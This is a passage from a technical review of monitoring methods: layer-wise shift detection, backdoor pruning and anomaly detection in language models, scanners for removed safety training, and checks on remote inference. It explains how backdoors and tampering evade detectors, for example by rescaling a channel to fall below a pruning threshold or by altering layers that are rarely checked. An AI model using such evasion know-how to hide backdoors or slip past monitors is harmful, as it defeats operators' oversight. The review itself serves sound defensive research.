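AUROC = Φ( m / (√2 σ) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In this made-up network, the shift starts at half a standard deviation:

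| Stage | Gain for the shift | Growth of ordinary variation | Shift in standard deviations | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | | | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| After layer 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| After layer 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.76 |
| After layer 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.92 |

The shift grows only at layer 1, which does not improve detection. The AUROC is highest after layer 3, which halves the shift but shrinks ordinary variation even more. Across these three layers, gain and AUROC are negatively correlated. A real test should therefore also record how much each layer scales ordinary variation in the direction of the shift. Researchers could then check whether gain predicts detection by itself or only when divided by that scaling factor.

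Measuring how much each layer amplifies a shift requires a clean original for every shifted input, so the test can cover corruptions and typos but not new classes. To keep this pairing from helping the detector, researchers should fit it on one set of ordinary inputs and compute the AUROC for separating a second set from shifted versions of a third. They should use the same type of detector at every layer and decide in advance whether high or low scores indicate a shift.

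Because the gain describes a step between two layers and the AUROC describes a single layer, a test should compare the gain with the change in AUROC over the same step, and the accumulated difference with the AUROC itself. Both comparisons need an absolute and a relative version. As in Labiosa and colleagues' study, one model and one shift provide only a few independent observations, so the test would need many models and shifts. It would also need to show that the gain predicts detection better than depth alone.

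Even a strong correlation between gain and AUROC might be of no practical use. If every layer had an AUROC between 0.98 and 0.99, the choice of layer would hardly matter. It would be more useful to report how much AUROC is lost by monitoring the layer with the highest gain instead of the layer with the highest AUROC, and to compare that with the loss from always monitoring the final layer or a middle one. The operator doesn't know the next shift in advance, so the gains should be measured on some shifts and the AUROC on another.

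Guglielmo and Masana's experiment on corrupted CIFAR-10 images is probably the easiest place to start, because every corrupted image has an original and they have already scored all the layers of a ResNet-18 on 19 corruptions. Researchers could also measure the gains, choose a layer using 18 of the corruptions, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each corruption. The result would apply to one small image classifier, and language models would need their own test with typos or rewrites.

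## Choosing components to monitor for tampering

None of the monitors for distribution shift uses layers selected by gain. Some defenses against tampering come closer, because they let an operator inspect a model's weights for unusual sensitivity before anyone uses a trigger. How useful this inspection is depends on whether someone has planted a trigger, edited the weights or altered the computation on a remote server.

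### Pruning the most sensitive channels

An image classifier with a backdoor assigns a picture to the attacker's chosen class whenever the trigger, such as a small patch, is present. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, start from the idea that some channels, the units that each produce one feature map, must respond strongly to this small change. Such channels should have unusually high Lipschitz constants. For channel k of layer l, the constant of the whole path from the image to the channel is at most

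‖w_k‖ × ‖W₁‖ × … × ‖W_(l−1)‖,

where w_k holds the channel's own weights and the other factors are the spectral norms of the earlier layers. All channels in a layer share those other factors, so ranking them requires only ‖w_k‖. The method removes every channel whose norm exceeds

mean + u × standard deviation,

with both statistics taken over the channels of the same layer. If the norms in a layer average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, then u = 3 removes the channels above 1.6. The calculation uses no images and took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor for a ResNet-18.

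To test the idea, Zheng and colleagues ran a backdoored ResNet-18 on the same images with and without the trigger and averaged the size of the difference at each channel. They call this average the trigger-activated change. Channels with the largest change usually had high bounds too. They describe the correlation as strong, but show it only in a scatter plot for one attack and give no coefficient.

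The pruning results are more convincing. These are averages over seven attacks on each dataset, with u = 3 for CIFAR-10 and u = 5 for Tiny ImageNet:

| | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success before pruning | 98.7% | 97.5% |
| Attack success after pruning | 2.8% | 1.9% |
| Clean accuracy before pruning | 94.0% | 63.4% |
| Clean accuracy after pruning | 93.4% | 62.4% |

The hardest attack to remove generates a different trigger for every image, and it still succeeded 9.9% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 8.7% on Tiny ImageNet. Four other defenses, which needed 500 clean images, left average success rates of 4.3% to 39.3% on CIFAR-10. Three of the seven results for one of these defenses are identical to those for another, which suggests a copying error. An error there would not affect the results for channel pruning.

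In this case, a bound on amplification did guide the choice of components, and removing those components disabled the backdoor.

### What a channel's norm leaves out

The bound covers the network only up to the channel, so it has no clear connection to the network's output. A channel's influence on the class scores also depends on its weights in the next layer, which can make a weak response to a trigger decisive or leave a strong one with little effect.

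An attacker can also use the arbitrary scaling that distorts comparisons between layers of a ReLU network to hide a single channel. If the attacker halves the channel's weights and offset and doubles the next layer's weights on that channel, the backdoor still works, but a norm of 2.0 falls to 1.0, below the threshold of 1.6. Scaling a whole layer would not hide the channel, because the threshold would scale too. All seven attacks on each dataset predate the method, so the results do not show how well it would work against an attacker who anticipated it.

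The threshold also limits how many channels the method can remove. However the norms are distributed, at most 1 / (1 + u²) of them can lie more than u standard deviations above their mean. That is 10% of a layer for u = 3 and about 4% for u = 5. The limit helps preserve accuracy, but a backdoor spread evenly over a fifth of a layer's channels would survive. The best value of u varies by architecture. It was about 9 for VGG-16, but that value did not work for the other architectures.

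Li, Yu and Yi (2024), in *Rethinking Pruning for Backdoor Mitigation*, also criticize pruning rules based only on a neuron's local properties. They report that several recent methods, including channel pruning, often reduce clean accuracy by more than 2% and need different settings for different attacks. When they removed the channels of a backdoored ResNet-18 one at a time, some mattered for both clean and triggered images, so no threshold could completely separate the two functions. They also found that backdoor channels tend to have strong connections to backdoor channels in the previous layer, and that these connections amplify the response to the trigger. A channel's norm does not show whether its large weights connect it to other backdoor channels.

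Other defenses test the whole network. *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) searches for small changes to the weights that increase the network's error on clean images as much as possible. These changes make a backdoored network misclassify many images as the attacker's class, while a clean network makes fewer errors and does not favor one class as strongly. This method also exploits unusual sensitivity, but measures it at the output.

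### Detecting unusual processing in language models

In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) looked for the parts of a language model involved in a backdoor. They trained small GPT-2-style models to switch from positive to negative words after a trigger, then replaced the output of one attention or MLP block at a time with its average over inputs without the trigger. Replacing any of the three MLP blocks eliminated the negative words, while replacing a later attention block sometimes produced more of them. Activation patching was inconclusive because the inserted activations disrupted the model too much.

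From these tests and others on a larger GPT-2, the researchers conclude that MLP blocks in early layers matter most. But when they froze the MLP blocks during the poisoning, the small models still learned a backdoor, though a weaker one. The backdoor's location therefore depends partly on which weights the attacker can train. These experiments also require the trigger, which an operator normally does not have.

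Mechanistic anomaly detection avoids this requirement. It flags outputs that a model seems to have produced in an unusual way, without assuming what the trigger looks like. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when one set of names appeared in the prompt and to follow a flawed rule when another set appeared. They fitted detectors to easy questions with names from the first set, then tested them on hard questions with new names from both sets.

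One type of detector uses the Mahalanobis distance of an activation h from the average activation μ:

distance² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ),

where Σ is the covariance of ordinary activations. It measures each deviation relative to the ordinary variation in the same direction. If a layer multiplies activations by an invertible matrix W, then h − μ becomes W(h − μ) and Σ becomes WΣWᵀ, so the distance stays exactly the same, however much W amplifies the anomaly. Only nonlinear steps, or steps that discard information, can change it.

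Another type of detector uses features derived from patching. For each attention head, Johnston and colleagues estimated how much the score for "Yes" minus the score for "No" would change if they replaced the head's output with its average. A gradient approximation spared them a separate run for every head. They then looked for unusual patterns in these estimated effects. This comes closer to asking which components determine the answer, but on average it did not improve detection. The table gives AUROCs:

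| Features | Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Estimated head effects | Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Estimated head effects | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |

The local outlier factor measures how isolated an example is compared with its nearest neighbors.

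Results varied widely by task. On arithmetic, the best detectors often reached an AUROC of 1.000, but for Llama's answers about city populations, the best reached only 0.581. Detectors using head effects did modestly better in several cases where those using activations were no better than guessing, while the reverse was much rarer. Simply joining the two sets of features did not help.

The choice of layer made a moderate difference. For each detector, the results by task list one layer, which is the same for every task. These are the AUROCs for the Mahalanobis distance of activations:

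| Model and layer | Task | Average over layers | At the listed layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 10 | Addition | 0.925 | 1.000 |
| Llama, layer 10 | Multiplication | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Llama, layer 10 | Modular addition | 0.867 | 1.000 |
| Mistral, layer 25 | Addition | 0.891 | 1.000 |
| Mistral, layer 25 | Multiplication | 0.857 | 1.000 |
| Mistral, layer 25 | Modular addition | 0.875 | 0.955 |
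| Mistral, layer 25 | Hemisphere of a city | 0.812 | 0.796 |

The same detector did well in early layers of one model and late layers of the other, and the layer that worked for arithmetic was slightly worse than average for geography. Johnston and colleagues did not measure gain, but they found that detector performance tracked the squared distance between the two groups' average activations, divided by the total variance. No detector did well where this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly where it was above 0.1. This supports the earlier argument that the size of a disturbance matters only in relation to ordinary variation.

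The detectors were about as accurate when both rules gave the same answer as when they gave different ones. For the Mahalanobis distance in Mistral, the AUROCs were 0.828 and 0.790, respectively. The detectors therefore seem to respond to the context that selects the flawed rule, whether or not the rule makes the answer wrong.

### Comparing how losses respond to weight changes

Activations can look ordinary even when a model is following a hidden rule, and an attacker can train a model to make them look ordinary. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a detector that does not use activations. It makes many copies of the model, each with small random changes to the weights. For each copy, it records the loss on a set of trusted examples and on the input under test, using the original model's output as the correct answer for that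 input. It flags the input if its loss does not rise and fall with the losses on the trusted examples across the copies.

Suppose that in four altered copies of a model, the loss on a trusted example changes by 1, −1, 2 and −2. If the loss on a new input changes by 0.5, −0.5, 1 and −1, the correlation is 1, which suggests that both losses depend on the same parts of the model. If the loss on the new input instead changes by 2, −2, −1 and 1, the correlation is 0. Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden backdoor has to rely on weight changes that barely affect ordinary behavior, because otherwise the model's accuracy would fall and someone would notice. The loss on an input that triggers the backdoor should therefore respond to different perturbations than the loss on trusted examples does.

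The advantage was largest for a trigger that requires the model to understand the text. Keenan and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B to misbehave when a biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer:

| Detector | AUROC, fixed trigger phrase | AUROC, software engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.943 | 0.554 |
| Autoencoder on activations | 0.956 | 0.454 |
| TED, based on the topology of activations | 0.972 | 0.761 |
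| Correlation of losses | 1.000 | 0.982 |

The activations may contain information about the trigger even though the Mahalanobis distance failed. The model has to represent the user's job somewhere to act on it. But jobs also vary among ordinary users, so an activation is not unusual just because the user is a software engineer.

Keenan and colleagues perturb the weights and measure only the loss, so they do not choose a layer. Their method requires many forward passes and gradient computations, so they suggest using it only on inputs already flagged by an activation monitor, which needs less compute. The system can then catch only attacks that the activation monitor flags. If the monitor's AUROC on a trigger is close to 0.5, it has to flag nearly all inputs to avoid missing attacks.

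### Scanning for removed safety training

Some people edit the weights of open models so that they no longer refuse harmful requests. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, describes a scanner for such edits. It runs 16 pairs of prompts, such as a question about building a bomb and one about building a birdhouse, and records the activations at the last token. It then projects them onto the line between the two groups' averages and computes

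separation = (average for harmful − average for harmless) / pooled standard deviation.

The scanner does this at layers between 40% and 80% of the way through the model and uses the layer with the largest separation. It passes a model if the separation exceeds 3.5, issues a warning between 2 and 3.5, and otherwise rates the model as critical. Messenger also sent 20 harmful requests to each of 14 models. The table shows seven of them:

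| Model | Separation | Rating | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5.67 | Pass | 57% |
| Edited to remove refusals | 3.33 | Warning | 93% |
| DarkIdol, an "uncensored" fine-tune | 5.45 | Pass | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B without instruction training | 0.69 | Critical | 75% |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | 4.66 | Pass | 5% |
| Edited to remove refusals | 4.54 | Pass | 100% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 1.39 | Critical | 95% |

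To test the thresholds, Messenger recalculated them 14 times, each time leaving out one model and then classifying it. The scanner's result matched the model's label in 10 of 14 cases. Two of the four disagreements are not clearly errors. Mistral is labeled a normal instruction-trained model but answered almost every harmful request, and the scanner's verdict on the edited Llama was more severe than its label. The other two, the edited Gemma and DarkIdol, are real misses.

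The separations are also imprecise. With only 16 pairs, the 95% intervals had a median width of 3.4, and 62% of them included the passing threshold. The separations also tend to be too large, because the same prompts determine both the direction and the separation along it.

A scanner that selects the layer with the largest separation makes a tampered model look less damaged, because it selects the layer where the damage is least visible. In the unedited Llama, the separation was largest at layer 13. In the edited Llama, the separation at layer 13 was 2.42, but the scanner reported 3.33, probably because it had selected a different layer. An operator with a clean copy of the model could avoid this by choosing the layer on that copy and using the same layer in every scan.

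Checking more layers would not have exposed either of the missed models. Messenger measured the separation between harmful and harmless requests from 20% to 90% of the way through the network. In DarkIdol it never fell below 4.01, and in the edited Gemma it stayed close to the unedited model's values. A model can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones after someone has changed how it acts on the distinction. Zavattari and colleagues likewise found, with ambiguous requests, that being able to read information from a model did not mean being able to predict its behavior.

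The scanner's optional second check compares the direction between the two groups with the direction in a clean copy. Neither check catches DarkIdol. Messenger reports that the second check catches the edited Gemma, but the result depends on the layer. At layer 33, the best layer of the unedited Gemma, the cosine similarity was 0.83 and the separation had fallen by 15%, both within the scanner's limits of 0.8 and 20%. The similarity was as low as 0.70 in the middle layers, so an operator would have to compare directions there too.

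Amplification played no part in the choice of layer, which depends only on the separation.

### Monitoring the difference between two sets of weights

An operator who has the original model can inspect the weight changes directly. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones to get ΔW for each matrix that writes to the residual stream. For an activation a, the change in the matrix's output is ΔW·a, so the singular values of ΔW are gains. The largest is the maximum ratio of the size of the output change to the size of a, and the corresponding left singular vector gives the direction of that change.

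Their method, WeightWatch, monitors 20 such directions for the attention output and 20 for the MLP output in every layer. During normal traffic, it records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between the activations and each direction. It flags an input if any token's similarity falls outside the recorded range, then widens the range to include the new value. The method needs no examples of the trigger. Across nine backdoor setups, it flagged 93% to 100% of responses to prompts with a trigger, with false positives below 1%.

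The false positive rate has an upper bound. If n harmless inputs arrive in random order, the last one has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so this bound falls below 1% only after 256,000 inputs. The actual rate can be much lower, because one unusual input often falls outside many ranges at once.

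The method may miss later uses of a trigger if the normal traffic used to set the ranges already contains it, or if the operator lets the method widen a range after a real attack. The operator should therefore not use flagged inputs to update the ranges until someone has reviewed them.

This is the strongest case for using a gain to choose what to monitor, but the gain is that of the edit, not of the model's response to an input. It also selects directions within every layer, so it doesn't narrow down the layers. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied the same decomposition to the fine-tuned weights alone, detection was perfect for some models and close to guessing for others. Even with the original model's weights, the method was less reliable for more diffuse changes. On three models trained to forget certain topics, it detected between 36% and 95% of questions about those topics.

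In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) tested whether a reviewer could find a backdoor before deployment by examining how fine-tuning had changed a model's weights. The backdoor made Gemma 3 270M, a small language model, write code that sent web requests to the wrong host. A script translated the main weight changes into a one-page list of affected words, and a language model reviewed the list along with a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do.

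| Evidence given to the reviewer | Backdoored models flagged, all layers fine-tuned | Backdoored models flagged, small adapters added |
|---|---|---|
| Weight difference | 40 of 47 | 0 of 48 |
| Output comparison on six ordinary tasks | 46 of 47 | 41 of 48 |

Using the weight difference, the reviewer also flagged 7 of 320 clean models. The output comparison lists words that are more likely under the fine-tuned model than under the original. It revealed most of the backdoors even though the operator did not know the trigger.

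In three development models, the 16 directions with the largest gain contained only 15% to 19% of the squared size of the change to a typical layer's MLP output matrix, so Bulut's script also evaluates the complete change in the last layer's MLP block. Bulut chose this block because its output goes straight to the final normalization and output layer, which lets the script translate it into words. The choice does not imply that the backdoor has its largest effect there.

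### Verifying computation on a remote server

A customer who uses a model on someone else's server sees only the answer. The provider could run a cheaper model, or an intruder could alter the activations. Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *TensorCommitments*, let the customer check parts of the computation without repeating all of it:

1. The server runs the model and returns the answer with a short cryptographic tag that commits it to all the activations.
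2. The customer then chooses which layers and entries to check.
3. The server reveals those entries and proves that they match the tag.
4. The customer recomputes them from their inputs and the published weights, allowing for a small numerical tolerance.

Because the tag comes first, the server cannot adjust the activations after it learns what the customer will check. It can still commit to an incorrect computation and hope that the customer checks something else. If the customer selects an altered layer with probability p, a fraction ρ of its entries are wrong and the customer samples k of them, the chance of detection is at least about

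p × (1 − (1 − ρ)^k).

With p = 0.5, ρ = 0.01 and k = 100, this is about 32%. Taking more samples from the layer can raise it to at most 50%, because the customer checks that layer only half the time.

### Why the last layer is not enough

If the server alters layer 5 but runs every later layer correctly, recomputing the last layer from its inputs will not detect the tampering, because that layer correctly processed activations that were already wrong.

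An existing method, TOPLOC, checks the last layer differently. The customer reruns the whole model and compares the largest entries of the last activation with those the server reported. This can reveal a change made in an earlier layer only if the change is still visible in those entries. Later layers may have damped it, or it may lie mostly in other entries and still alter the answer.

Baser and colleagues tested both methods on three ways in which a provider might save computing costs:

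| Change to the computation | Detected by TOPLOC | Detected by TensorCommitments |
|---|---|---|
| Weights stored with 4-bit precision | 62% | 90% |
| Low-rank approximation of the weights | 73% | 92% |
| Skipped layers | 97% | 99% |

The gap is largest for the approximations, which change the activations less than skipping layers does. These results support checking earlier layers, but they do not show how much choosing the right layers helps on its own, because the two methods also compare different things and set thresholds differently.

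### Ranking layers by their spectra

Baser and colleagues found that noise in some layers changes the output much more than noise in others. To decide where to check, however, they use a score computed from the weights alone. For each layer's weight matrix W, they take the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which are the squares of W's singular values. They then estimate how quickly the largest eigenvalues taper off:

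α = 1 + χ / (sum of log(Λ / Λ₀)),

where the sum covers the χ largest eigenvalues Λ, and Λ₀ is the next one down. If Λ₀ is 1 and the three largest are 8, 4 and 2, then α is 1.7. If they are 1.6, 1.4 and 1.2, it is 4.0. A low α means that the matrix stretches a few directions much more than the others. Layers with a low α and many parameters get the highest scores. The method then selects continuous blocks of layers with the highest total score that the customer can afford to check.

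This score does not measure amplification, because α depends only on ratios of eigenvalues. Doubling all the weights in a matrix doubles its spectral norm but leaves α unchanged. The ranking is therefore unaffected by the arbitrary scaling that affects Lipschitz constants, but two layers can have the same α even if one has ten times the gain of the other.

To test the ranking, Baser and colleagues ran 1,000 attacks on each model, adding noise to a random half of the layers and making sure that the output changed. They measured coverage, the share of altered layers that fell within the selected blocks. Spectral scores improved median coverage by up to 75% over other selection methods. But this test is easy in one respect, because when half the layers are altered, five layers picked at random would include at least one altered layer about 97% of the time. High coverage matters more against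 a server that alters a single layer, which this experiment does not test.

A further experiment is more informative about the ranking. If the customer always checks the same layers, a server that knows the rule can alter the others without risk. The customer can instead follow the spectral ranking only some of the time and otherwise choose at random. Baser and colleagues measured how many attacks went undetected when the server knew this policy:

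| How often the customer follows the ranking | Undetected attacks, all | Undetected attacks that changed the output |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 19.8% | 10.6% |
| 25% | 22.9% | 6.8% |
| 50% | 35.1% | 5.4% |
| 75% | 62.7% | 4.2% |
| Always | 100% | 4.0% |

When the customer always followed the ranking, every attack hit only unchecked layers, but only 4% of the attacks changed the output. When the customer chose layers at random, about half of the undetected attacks changed it. The low-ranked layers therefore seem to matter less, at least for noise of the size tested. But if the customer always followed the ranking, a server that found a harmful change to a low-ranked layer could repeat it indefinitely. Following the ranking 75% of the time lets through almost as few harmful attacks and gives every layer some chance of being checked, as long as the customer is able to check each one.
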